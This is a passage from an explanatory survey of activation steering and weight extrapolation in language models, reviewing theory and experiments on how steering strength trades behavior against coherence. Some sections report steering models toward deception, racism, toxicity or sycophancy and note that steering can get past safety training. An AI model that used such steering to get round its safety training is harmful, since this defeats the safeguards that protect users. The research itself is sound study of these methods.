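The steered model also has to predict ordinary text. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better, and perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering raises it by about

½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of M among the likely next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy. At first, steering away from a concept therefore costs as much as steering toward it.

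In the three-word example, V is 0.89. At α = 0.1, the joyful words' share rises from 0.31 to 0.355, and the cross-entropy rises by 0.0046. At α = 0.2, the share reaches 0.403, and the total rise in cross-entropy is 0.0188. Doubling the strength roughly doubles the gain in share but quadruples the rise in cross-entropy. Weak steering therefore increases the share with little added cross-entropy, while each further increase in strength adds more cross-entropy relative to the gain.

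Researchers had already seen this pattern in experiments. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) reports that the effect of steering grew in proportion to α, while the logarithm of perplexity grew roughly with α².

An earlier theory, from Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, gives a lower bound on how strongly the model shows the desired behavior and an upper bound on the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. As steering strength increases, the lower bound follows an S-curve. The upper bound falls with the square of the strength when the strength is near zero, then approaches zero more slowly. Wolf and colleagues assume that the steering vector cleanly separates good from bad answers for the desired behavior and adds random noise to the scores of unrelated answers. Taimeskhanov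 and colleagues describe their result as the first theoretical account of how performance varies with α, which is fair for cross-entropy but not for performance in general.

Wolf and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 2 13B, steering one toward harmless and non-racist answers and the other toward harmful and racist ones. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the model's usual behavior in every case, with a moderate loss of accuracy on knowledge questions. The theory predicted the shapes of the curves well, but their steepness less well. The constant that determines how fast the behavior changes was between 0.5 and 3 when they fitted it to the curves, but between 0.1 and 0.4 when they estimated it directly from the activations.

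The claim that any steering worsens a model's predictions assumes perfect training and averages over all kinds of text. A real model is not exactly at the minimum of its training loss, so a small amount of steering could happen to improve its predictions. Steering toward joy could also improve predictions of joyful text.

### Why the damage levels off in a transformer

In the simplified model, the cross-entropy rises without limit. With the three invented words, it eventually grows by about 2.4 per unit of α. In a transformer, normalization stops this growth.

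Each layer normalizes its input, so what it adds to the residual stream stays within fixed bounds, no matter how large α is. After the last layer, the activation is

h + αv + R

where R is the sum of everything that the later layers added. As α grows, αv becomes much larger than h and R. The model then normalizes this total once more before computing the token scores, which removes the size and leaves almost nothing but the direction of v.

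At very high α, the next-token probabilities therefore depend on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt. A visitor who asks when the library closes and one who has lost an umbrella would get replies drawn from the same few words. The model is useless by the time the cross-entropy levels off, which happens because the probabilities have stopped changing.

Suppose, for example, that h has length 100, v has length 10 and they are at right angles. If we ignore R, steering turns the activation 17° toward v at α = 3, 45° at α = 10 and 84° at α = 100, so the first 10 units of strength turn it more than the next 90.

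So a dose-response curve can flatten either because the concept's probability is close to 1 or because the activation already points almost entirely along v. In the second case, the concept's probability can be well below 1, because v alone determines the final probabilities. The proof doesn't guarantee that words related to the concept will be among the most likely.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They used twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, medicine and mathematics. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that expressed it. The comparison texts either expressed the opposite or were generated by the model under test from an empty prompt. Vectors made from only ten texts of each kind gave similar patterns.

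To check the predictions for single words, the researchers followed the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. As predicted, the probability of most tokens rose, peaked and fell, while that of a few kept rising. When the researchers steered the last layer, the tokens that became most likely were those with the highest or lowest M. This generally did not hold in middle layers, so there the theory predicts the shape of the curves but not which word becomes most likely.

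To measure the concept's total, they generated 32 texts for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. A single related word counted, even in a meaningless sentence. This measure can stay flat while the underlying probabilities rise. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, it will probably still not appear in a few hundred short texts.

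The curves were mostly S-shaped, but the paper describes this prediction as only partly confirmed and "more often true than false". It reports several kinds of exception:

- Steering an early layer gave erratic curves, and the words that became likely had less to do with the concept.
- Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
- Harder concepts such as lying gave less regular curves than easy ones such as joy. "Truth" was among the likely words at α = 200 for lying, so the vector seems to have captured the topic of lying more than the act.
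- At some strengths, a punctuation mark became the most likely token, and the text degenerated before concept words took over.
- When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A more precise prompt for the judge removed most of the first rise.

Three judge models trained to follow instructions produced similar S-curves, while a small judge model without such training gave unreliable results.

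The predictions were most accurate for cross-entropy. The researchers measured it on a million tokens of web text, and in all the models it was U-shaped around α = 0 and flat at large strengths. For evil, they also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that it fell as α increased.

They suggest using the theory to choose α in two steps. An engineer would first find the strength at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt. Below that strength, the engineer would look for the α that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a fixed limit. This narrows the search, but the engineer still has to measure both curves for each model and concept.

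### Steering changes both direction and length

Adding αv to an activation turns it toward v and usually also makes it longer. The same addition turns a longer activation less. At α = 10, the activation of length 100 turned 45°, but one of length 200 would turn only 27°. Because activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, *Angular Steering* (2025) proposes rotating the activation toward the concept without changing its length.

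In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether the length matters. They studied truthfulness, toxicity and two sets of texts with positive or negative sentiment, in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered each model at one layer, three quarters of the way through.

They first trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the whole activation, from its direction alone or from its length alone. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the classifiers that used only the direction came within one percentage point of the accuracy of those that used the whole activation. The classifiers that used only the length were 45% to 58% accurate, which is close to guessing. So the information about these concepts is almost entirely in the direction.

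They then controlled each activation's direction and length separately. They measured direction by its cosine with the steering vector, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when the two line up. They rotated every activation to each target cosine and tried several lengths. The table shows the average results at the original length and at 1.2 times the original. Gain is the change in the score for the steered behavior, in percentage points, and perplexity is relative to the unsteered model.

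| Target cosine | Gain, original length | Gain, 20% longer | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 8.0× | 6.2× |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 152× | 84× |

When the rotation was strong, length had little effect on the behavior but a large effect on perplexity. At a cosine of 0.7, the longer activations always had the lowest perplexity, but even 84 times the normal perplexity is far too high for usable text. More importantly, the strong rotations achieved little. At the original length, raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 added 0.7 points to the gain and multiplied perplexity by almost five, and raising it to 0.7 reduced the gain and increased perplexity further.

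Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the concept. Another possible explanation is that normalization limits the size of what later layers add, so they change the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one. This may keep the damage from spreading as far. Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

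Their other comparisons make the role of length less clear. In one, they chose a separate α for each token so that addition reached the same cosine as rotation. The two methods' activations then differed only in length, and at high cosines the longer ones from addition gave much lower perplexity. But when they used a single α for all tokens, shrinking the activations back to their original length made little difference.

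How the change is distributed over tokens also matters. Turning every token's activation by the same angle gave much higher perplexity than adding the same vector to every activation and then restoring its length. Both methods kept the original lengths and had the same average cosine, but they gave individual tokens different cosines. Uneven effects are a particular concern in Gemma 2 9B, where the length of activations at the end of a prompt typically varied by about 53% of the average, compared with 6% to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models.

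A single α therefore sets both direction and length at once, and it sets them differently for each token.

### What the theory leaves out

In the simplified model, each text has one concept and each word belongs to one concept. But a polite reply about closing time combines courtesy, opening hours and ordinary grammar, and words such as "the" belong to no particular concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic and leave mixed texts to future work. Their main results would still hold under looser assumptions, as long as only the concept's own words have a positive M.

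Real examples may well break that condition. If the library's polite replies also tend to agree with the visitor, words of agreement will have a positive M too. Steering toward politeness will then also multiply the probabilities of those words, and agreement will grow as an off-target effect.

The theorems also cover only one next token after a fixed context. In a longer reply, each token becomes part of the context for the next, so small errors can add up. If steering gives each token a 1% chance of ruining the reply, and these chances are independent, a 100-token reply avoids this only 37% of the time. Wolf and colleagues extend their bounds to longer answers by applying them at every token. But courtesy also depends on the reply as a whole. "Six. It's on the door." is curt but contains no rude word, so a theory about the probabilities of rude words can't explain why it is discourteous.

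The theory leaves out graded traits, which is its most important omission for someone who wants a 7. M measures how characteristic a word is of the examples with the concept, not how strongly the word expresses the concept. In the invented example, "ecstatic" is the stronger word and also has the higher M, but a stronger word needn't have a higher M. Suppose that "kindly" is 50 times as likely in the polite replies as in the rude ones, and "grateful" only 10 times. Strong steering will then favor "kindly", even if visitors find "grateful" more polite.

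The theory predicts only that raising α makes the next word more typical of the polite examples as a group, compared with the rude ones. Experiments with judges are needed to test whether readers would also rate the whole reply as more polite.

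## Measured effects of steering strength on language models

Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at strengths from 1 to 20 and had another language model judge the replies. The behaviors included personality traits such as extraversion, misalignment behaviors such as deception, character types such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and matters of style such as capital letters.

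For each behavior, the researchers wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for the opposite or for neutral behavior, then combined every prompt with 20 questions. They computed the steering vector from the two sets at layer 15 and added it at the same layer. Nearly all of the tested range was above α = 1, so they were almost always steering for more of the behavior than the examples showed on average. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the behavior, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

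For most behaviors, the behavior score peaked at a low to moderate steering strength, while coherence and relevance fell from the start and came close to zero at the highest strengths. A few behaviors, mostly to do with formatting, kept gaining from stronger steering.

Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompts that described the behavior. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages don't show how much of the loss comes from the strongest steering settings.

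### Which behaviors respond

The table compares four of the five kinds of behavior. The last two columns give average behavior scores for the same Llama model.

| Kind of behavior | Curve as strength rises | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Lower peak, early decline | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors | Lower peak, early decline | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | Among the highest peaks | 67.1 | 88.7 |
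| Public figures | Worst overall, early loss of quality | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can change a model's manner but can't supply knowledge that the context hasn't already brought up. For example, a prompt that names Marie Curie brings up the facts of her life, which the vector couldn't supply by itself.

Steering beat prompting on misalignment behaviors even though its effect on them fades early as strength increases. A user needs only one strength that works, and the score can be high before it falls. Prompting also scored only 69.4 on these behaviors, compared with about 89 for characters and public figures, so steering had a lower score to beat. Llama's safety training probably makes it less likely to follow an instruction to deceive, whereas steering gives it no instruction to refuse.

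Results for individual traits also varied widely around the average lead of two points. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination (stating made-up facts) but lower on psychopathy. Hallucination may be a special case, because a model that is losing coherence will make things up anyway. The judge would then count damage from strong steering as success.

Character types reached some of the highest peaks on the curves, yet they averaged well below personality traits, which peaked lower. The averages probably come from a different mix of strengths than the curves do, but the paper doesn't report which strengths it used for the comparison with prompting.

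*Mind the Performance Gap* also reports that the effect of steering differs greatly between behaviors. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a description such as "be funny" into a steering vector and sets the strength itself. Two Llama models answered 171 multiple-choice questions in 14 styles. Without steering, the 8-billion-parameter model got 64% right. Its score fell to 61% when it was steered to be concise, 32% when steered to be humorous, and 25% when steered to be educational.

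The styles that did the most damage were mostly ones missing from the model's ordinary answers. Answers to exam questions are usually professional already, so steering toward professionalism changes little, while steering toward humor takes the model far from its usual output. For the library, this suggests that extra courtesy should do less damage than humor, since a language model's replies are usually fairly polite already.

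### How the examples affect the usable strength

Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples used to make each vector. With few examples, the behavior score peaked at a low strength. With more examples, the score kept rising to higher strengths, and text quality collapsed at a higher strength. They illustrate this with the vegan persona, comparing vectors made from about 10 examples with vectors made from 100 or more.

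Averaging explains why this would happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true gap between polite and impolite activations has length 10, and that a vector from ten examples also contains an error of length 10 in an unrelated direction. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred examples reduce it to about 3. At α = 5, both vectors push the activation by 50 toward politeness, but the ten-example vector also pushes it by 50 in the unrelated direction, compared with about 16 for the hundred-example vector. The error makes the vector longer without making it more useful, which fits Bas and Novak's observation that the vectors got shorter and steering improved as they added examples.

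Across the 50 behaviors, the size of the gap between the two groups of examples had almost no correlation with the average behavior score (−0.045), so behaviors with a wider gap did not appear easier to steer. The paper describes the gap in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in behavior scores, so it isn't certain which difference was used in the correlation.

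Another geometric measure does have some predictive value. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. Each feature has a direction that can be used for steering. Khan and colleagues looked for the smallest strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose directions had many close neighbors needed less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.546 in Gemma 2 9B and −0.288 in the 2B model at the same layer. They suggest that pushing along one direction also pushes partly along similar ones, which helps if the neighbors promote the same behavior. However, the measure is useful only for ranking features, as it explained almost none of the variation in the actual strength required.

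Labeling errors also change the effective steering strength. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) swapped the positive and negative examples in some training pairs. This shortened the steering vector but barely changed its direction. If a fraction p of the pairs is swapped, the average difference between positive and negative examples shrinks to about 1 − 2p of its true length. So if the library's raters mix up a fifth of their pairs, the vector is 60% of its true length, and α = 5 has the effect of α = 3.

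Random text in the dataset also shortened the vector. Steering still worked fairly well when up to 10% or 20% of the data was bad, and Anderson and colleagues note that retuning the strength should undo most of the harm from swapped labels. Retuning can't fix the problem when the bad examples all show some other behavior, because they turn the vector toward it.

### Why the measured curve falls when theory predicts a plateau

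Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict that the total probability of a concept's words follows an S-curve that levels off near 1, but Bas and Novak's curves rise and then fall. Part of the difference is probably in the measurement. The theory concerns the probability of words, while GPT-4.1 judged how well whole replies showed the behavior. For example, forty thank-yous in a row consist entirely of polite words, but a judge may well decide that they aren't a polite reply to a question about closing time.

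An experiment on summaries supports this explanation. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models while they summarized chat messages, news stories and scientific papers. They used steering strengths from −5 to 5 and measured sentiment with two automatic classifiers, one of which relies on a dictionary of positive and negative words. In Llama 3 8B, both sentiment scores kept rising up to a strength of 5, but the summaries' quality, measured by similarity to human-written ones, held steady up to about 1.5 and then fell continuously.

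Measures based on words can fall at high steering strength too, so the choice of judge isn't the whole explanation. Braun and colleagues also steered summaries toward particular topics and scored them by the words associated with each topic. These scores rose up to a strength of 2 and were lower at 5. The theory allows for this, since it doesn't guarantee that the words favored at very high strength belong to the concept.

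Bas and Novak's results can't show how much of their decline came from the judge and how much from an actual loss of the behavior. To find out, one could score the same replies twice, once with their judge and once with a judge instructed to ignore grammar and coherence, as in *AxBench*.

Braun and colleagues describe two stages of breakdown. First, the model invents facts that fit the target, especially when the target is content, such as sentiment, rather than style. At higher strengths, it repeats words associated with the target. The library's model might first falsely promise a visitor a free umbrella, then thank the visitor over and over at higher strengths. The first stage is harder to detect because a false promise can be fluent, courteous and relevant.

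Toxicity scores, by contrast, stayed near zero until the steering strength reached about 2, although the quality of the summaries had begun to drop sharply above 1. Braun and colleagues attribute the delay to safety training. When they combined steering with a prompt that asked for toxic text, the model produced it without breaking down completely. Combining prompting with moderate steering also worked best for the other properties.

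### Steering toward a storm

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* combines ordered examples with steering. A literary artist rated all 529 paragraphs of Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* on the Beaufort scale, from 0 for calm to 12 for a hurricane. The steering vector comes from only 74 calm paragraphs and 117 stormy ones, but a probe was trained on all 529 to estimate a passage's rating from the model's activations. The probe's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the artist's ratings.

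The researchers steered Llama 3.2 3B at each of its 28 layers, using eight strengths between 5% and 50% of the normal activation length. They started from five calm and five stormy passages and steered in both directions. Steering changed the probe's score most in the middle layers at moderate to high strength, but the text also lost coherence there. A second model rated coherence from 1 to 5, because the probe alone could have given broken text a top score for storminess. Conrad's passages averaged 4.91, and text from the eight settings the researchers chose averaged 3.5.

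Steering easily made a calm passage stormy, but it was hard to make a stormy one calm. The paper doesn't explain why. The prompt may favor a storm whatever the preceding passage says, because it casts the model as the narrator of *Typhoon*. The difference could also come partly from the probe. If strong steering in either direction breaks the text, and the probe scores broken text as stormy, steering toward calm will appear to fail.

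For the final artwork, the model had to write a continuous story in which the wind rose and fell as it does in the novella. The table compares three methods on runs with one passage for every paragraph of the novella. The first score column shows the rank correlation between the intended force and the probe's estimate, averaged over runs of several lengths.

| Method | Match with intended force | Passages with faults |
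|---|---|---|
| Prompt that describes the force | 0.36 | 44% |
| Steering, one setting per force | 0.80 | 65% |
| Steering at eight settings, probe picks the closest | 0.96 | 58% |

The last method uses the probe both to choose passages and to grade them, so 0.96 overstates how well it works. When the artist rated shuffled passages without knowing their intended force, the correlation was 0.88 for this method and 0.29 for prompting. This method also gets eight attempts at each passage, while the others get one. Even with a single attempt, though, steering did much better than prompting in this small model.

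Even without steering, 50% of passages had faults such as invented characters or repeated phrases, because the model was continuing its own output for hundreds of steps. Errors in long texts lead to more errors: a passage was clean 82% of the time after ten clean passages, but only 28% of the time after ten faulty ones. A filter for faulty passages reduced them by half or more in runs with a long context, but it lowered the match with the intended force from 0.96 to 0.79.

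No target went above force 12, so the study tests control only within the scale. Although the vector doesn't use the middle grades, the study shows that a probe trained on them can be used to find which of several steered passages is closest to a 7 out of 12.

*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) gives another reason to vary steering strength from case to case. People usually take "some" to mean "not all", but they rarely take "warm" to mean "not hot". Cho pushed the representations of sentences with 121 such word pairs toward the "not" reading. The original order of the pairs disappeared when every pair got the same strength (correlations between −0.02 and 0.05 in four models). Correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 remained when the strength depended on each pair's known grade. However, some of that order came directly from the grades, and Cho measured the representations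 rather than generated text.

### Curves with other shapes

In synthesized speech, stronger steering can keep intensifying an emotion across the whole tested range. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, steered a model that reads sentences aloud. As they raised the strength from −60 to 60, the voice's similarity to real recordings of the target emotion rose smoothly from about 0.77 to 0.86. Steering a single feature was enough to produce a steady rise for happiness, while anger and sadness responded better to a combination of up to six features.

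Speech probably tolerates strong steering because the words are fixed. Steering one of the features raised the pitch by 23 hertz on average and made the voice louder, and neither change requires the model to find new content. In a separate test at high strength, a speech recognizer transcribed only 0.57% of the words incorrectly, compared with 2.86% for an ordinary steering vector. The range of strengths tested may also have ended before any breakdown.

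The similarity measure is not very specific either. Six randomly chosen features gave a similarity of 0.892 for anger, almost as high as the 0.912 for the selected ones. Human listeners noticed a much larger difference, rating the accuracy of the emotions at 3.22 out of 5 with the selected features and 1.82 with the random ones.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B that indicates whether the model's current approach is going well. When they steered along it during mathematics problems, the model expressed more confidence in its answers and changed its approach less often. Steering the other way had the opposite effects.

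They then applied the same vector to only one option in a list the user supplied. The model chose that option about 38% of the time without steering, and less often under strong steering in either direction. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the vector tracks the model's confidence in its own work, not the appeal of an option. The drop in both directions also suggests that strong steering interfered with how the model processed the option. A different vector, built to capture user approval, raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. A single steering vector can therefore produce curves of very different shapes, depending on where researchers apply it and what they measure.

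### Larger models

Larger models generally tolerate steering better. Braun and colleagues tested models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones stayed coherent and faithful to the source at strengths that badly damaged the smaller ones. In the test of Auto Steer, using steering instead of prompting lowered accuracy from 66% to 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 87% to 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Coherence, on a five-point scale, fell from 4.62 to 2.24 in the smaller model and from 4.94 to 3.89 in the larger one.

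Tolerance for strong steering is useful only if the behavior changes before the text breaks down. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small test of whether steering could make Google's Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence. Smaller models called the bird an owl while they could still solve simple programming problems, but the larger ones became incoherent first. On two further questions, tested on the three smaller models, the usable range of strengths again shrank as model size increased.

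This is weak evidence about steering in general, because the vectors came from very few examples and the programming test had only five questions. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, so steering at one point is less likely to change the answer. That would explain why the result differs from Braun and colleagues' finding, since a larger model may be easy to make more polite but still very hard to steer toward the wrong closing time.

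The choice of layer can matter more than model size. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with Gemma 2, 73 of 75 features reached the required effect at layer 20 of the 9B model, but only 54 of 100 did at layer 36. In the 2B model, 88 of 100 did.

### How to build a sound test

Steering a model far enough in any direction will change its behavior. To show that politeness in particular matters, the library would also have to steer with random vectors of the same length and compare the results. *Playing Devil's Advocate* did this with ten random vectors in a study of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. In Gemma 2 27B, a vector for the role of a skeptic roughly halved the odds of the answer that agreed with the user over the one that didn't, while random vectors lowered those odds by only 14% on average.

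Qwen 3 32B was far more sensitive. Random vectors also cut the odds by about half on average, with large differences between them. The skeptic vector lowered the odds by 84%, but this was little more than one standard deviation from the random average. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from disturbing the model with any vector. Bas and Novak report no random-vector control, so the same may be true of their curves.

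The steering strength has to be chosen on different data from the data used to measure its effect. If researchers try ten strengths on the same hundred questions and report the best result, that result will include some luck along with any real effect. *Playing Devil's Advocate* chose each strength on one half of the questions and measured the effect on the other. It repeated this with several random splits but used one final strength for all of them, so 12% to 15% of the questions in each test had also helped to set the strength in another split. Splitting the questions once at the start would have avoided this overlap.

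Researchers should also state the strength relative to the size of the activations, as the Beaufort study and Jiang and colleagues do, and test strengths that are close together. Braun and colleagues tested no strengths between 2 and 5, so the topic scores could have peaked anywhere between 1.5 and 5.

Discarding broken outputs can make a behavior seem to keep increasing with steering strength when its share of all replies is falling. Suppose that at high strength, 60 of the library's 100 replies are gibberish and 36 of the other 40 are polite. The library will report that 90% of replies were polite if it discards the gibberish, but 36% if it counts every reply.

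Studies differ widely in how they handle broken replies. *Mind the Performance Gap* counted a reply without a valid answer as wrong, so its accuracy figures include the damage. Khan and colleagues removed broken texts, about 24% of the total at one layer, before they calculated refusal rates. Bas and Novak treated refusals and replies without a usable score as missing, so the true decline may be steeper than their curves show. When comparing layers, Jiang and colleagues dropped any strength at which more than half of the output was broken. Looking at intact replies separately is useful because it shows whether the steering works when the model still functions, but a study that does this also has to report the share of broken replies alongside the result at every strength.

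Steering that breaks a model can appear to reduce its sycophancy. Unsteered, Qwen agreed with the user 84% of the time. A model too damaged to process the question would choose between the two answers at random and agree about 50% of the time. Its measured sycophancy would fall by 34 points, more than the 21-point drop from the best vector that left the model intact. *Playing Devil's Advocate* therefore flagged a setting as degraded when the agreement rate fell to about 50% and the difference between the two answers' probabilities was close to what random vectors produced.

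## Scaling weight changes and image sliders past their training range

Steering changes a model's activations, but users can also ask for more of a behavior by scaling up the change that training made to the model's weights. For example, the library could fine-tune a model (train it further) on its politest replies and then increase the resulting weight change by 50%.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call this weight change a task vector, written τ. With θ for the full list of a model's weights, the operation is

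τ = θ_tuned − θ_original

θ_new = θ_original + λτ

Setting the coefficient λ to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. At λ = 2, every weight moves twice as far as training moved it. If training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, that weight becomes 0.56 at λ = 2 and 0.47 at λ = −1.

The same arithmetic works with two trained models, A and B:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

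An α of 0 gives model A, 1 gives model B, and 2 gives 2θ_B − θ_A, which is as far past B as B is from A. A negative α goes past A. When α is outside the interval from 0 to 1, one of the two multipliers, α or 1 − α, is negative, so this is extrapolation in Ord's sense, applied to whole models.

Scaled weight changes and scaled steering vectors tend to give curves of similar shape, but a weight change has a clearer reference point because a coefficient of 1 gives the model that training produced. The library can measure how polite that model is, then check whether a coefficient of 1.5 gives more polite replies.

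### Training a bad habit in order to subtract it

Ilharco and colleagues extrapolated mainly in the negative direction. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, while fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered it only to 1.8%. A random vector of the same length had no effect, so the reduction depended on the task vector's direction.

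Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9, but the increase was small because the reported coefficient was the largest one tried, from 0 to 1, that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original. The experiment therefore doesn't show where subtraction starts to damage the text. It also didn't try coefficients above 1 in the positive direction, so it doesn't show whether scaling up the toxic model's weight change would make it more toxic than the fine-tuned model.

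In image classifiers, subtracting the weight change from fine-tuning lowered accuracy more on tasks where fine-tuning had raised it more. Ilharco and colleagues suspect that a small gain gives a less clear direction to reverse. They note that a behavior the model already shows strongly is therefore harder to remove, since further training on it changes little.

### Code models past the strictest training

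Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, applied the two-model version to a graded behavior, writing efficient programs. A program that tries every possibility may pass tests with small inputs but run out of time on large ones. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train several copies of a model, rewarding each copy for passing all tests below one of six input-length limits. The loosest limit was 100 characters, and the strictest included every test. The limits form a scale of how efficient a program must be to earn the reward.

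Training on stricter tests changed how models failed more than how many problems they solved. In one comparison on hard problems, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on tests of up to 1,000 characters exceeded the time or memory limit in 17.3% of attempts and gave wrong answers or crashed in 37.5%. When trained on all the tests, it did so in 8.7% and 49.0% of attempts, respectively. Some of the slow programs also had bugs that would have shown up with more time, but the trade-off remained when Zheng and colleagues reclassified those programs.

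They then took a model trained with loose tests as α = 0 and one trained with strict tests as α = 1, and tried values from −2 to 3. As α rose from 0 to 1, slow programs gradually gave way to wrong ones, and this trade-off continued past both ends. The share of problems solved stayed nearly flat from −0.5 to 1.5, although half of that range lies outside 0 to 1. Farther out, the trade-off was still visible, but the model solved fewer problems because it made more format errors, mostly by running out of tokens before giving a usable program.

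The stable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model, especially toward loose tests, where format errors dominated below α = −1. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the pattern was cleanest when the model could use a computer terminal. When it had to reason without tools, the results were more scattered and the pattern broke down earlier.

Fewer timeouts could mean that the model fails in other ways, so Zheng and colleagues also measured how fast the correct programs ran. On 141 problems that both α = 2 and the strict model had solved, the programs from α = 2 ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). A language model that compared the code attributed 48% of the improvements to better algorithms or data structures. These results are good evidence that the behavior itself kept growing past the strict model.

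On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, the speedup was 1.30. That figure is probably too high, because selecting problems where one model happened to be slow favors the other. α = 2 is also outside the range where the solve rate was flat, so the gain in speed comes with fewer solved problems.

A flat solve rate can also hide large changes in which problems the models solve. The models solved 24% of the hard problems at every value of α, 47% at only some values, and 29% at none. Two models at neighboring values shared more than 80% of their solved problems, while those at the two extremes shared about 55%. Zheng and colleagues use these differences by dividing a fixed number of attempts among five models with different coefficients. At 250 attempts per problem, this improved the success rate by 3.3% over the best single model, though they picked the five models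 using the same problems.

Scaling the whole weight difference also amplifies changes that contribute almost nothing to the intended effect. The difference between the loose and strict models was spread almost evenly over the network's 64 layers, but swapping only the middle 32 between the two models reproduced the full change in behavior. A coefficient of 2 doubles the changes in the other 32 layers as well.

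Extrapolation was much less useful with another pair of models. One was trained to solve a problem on a single attempt and the other to solve it in at least one of eight. Interpolating between them gave sensible results, but at −0.5 and 1.5 performance was worse both on one attempt and on a hundred. The two models also differed in how far their training had progressed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a direction can be less useful for extrapolation than for interpolation.

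### Two ways past the same driving model

In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) generate dangerous traffic situations for testing self-driving software. They fine-tuned two versions of a model that predicts how vehicles move, one mainly favoring aggressive driving that causes collisions and the other mainly favoring realistic driving. A user can mix the two sets of weights to choose how aggressive the other vehicle should be. When the tested car replayed a recorded human drive, collisions occurred in 16% of scenarios at an aggressiveness setting of 0, 50% at 0.5 and 76% at 1.

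For harsher tests, Nie and colleagues compared two ways of going beyond the aggressive model. Let θ₀ be the original model, and let Δ_agg and Δ_real be the changes that aggressive and realistic training made to its weights. Direct extrapolation continues along the line from the realistic model through the aggressive one. At a coefficient of 2, it gives

θ₀ + 2Δ_agg − Δ_real

The alternative is to start at the aggressive model and add the aggressive change again:

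θ₀ + 2Δ_agg

Direct extrapolation made the model's scores drop sharply outside the interval from 0 to 1. Adding multiples of the separate changes, which Nie and colleagues call preference vectors, kept the model much more stable, and its behavior continued to move in the intended direction.

The formulas differ only in the term −Δ_real. Direct extrapolation makes the driving more aggressive but also reverses the training in realism, which the user still wants. The two weight changes probably also share a part, because both trainings ranked any route that respected the road map above any route that didn't. Direct extrapolation leaves that shared part at its trained strength, since 2 − 1 = 1, while adding the aggressive change again doubles it. The doubling may help keep the vehicle on the road, though Nie and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The two methods also move the weights by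 different distances at the same coefficient, which could explain some of the gap between them.

Zheng and colleagues also used direct extrapolation, and it worked over a fairly wide range. This is probably because their loose and strict models had the same starting point, problems and training method, and differed only in how strict the tests were. They consider this a precondition, because otherwise the difference between the two models would combine several changes. The aggressive and realistic drivers, by contrast, had opposing goals, and moving away from one meant losing something valuable.

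For the library, the natural pair would be a model trained on polite replies and one trained on curt replies to the same questions. If the second model were trained on short, accurate replies instead, extrapolating past the polite model could make the answers longer and less accurate as well as more polite.

### Where three times the change is worse than none

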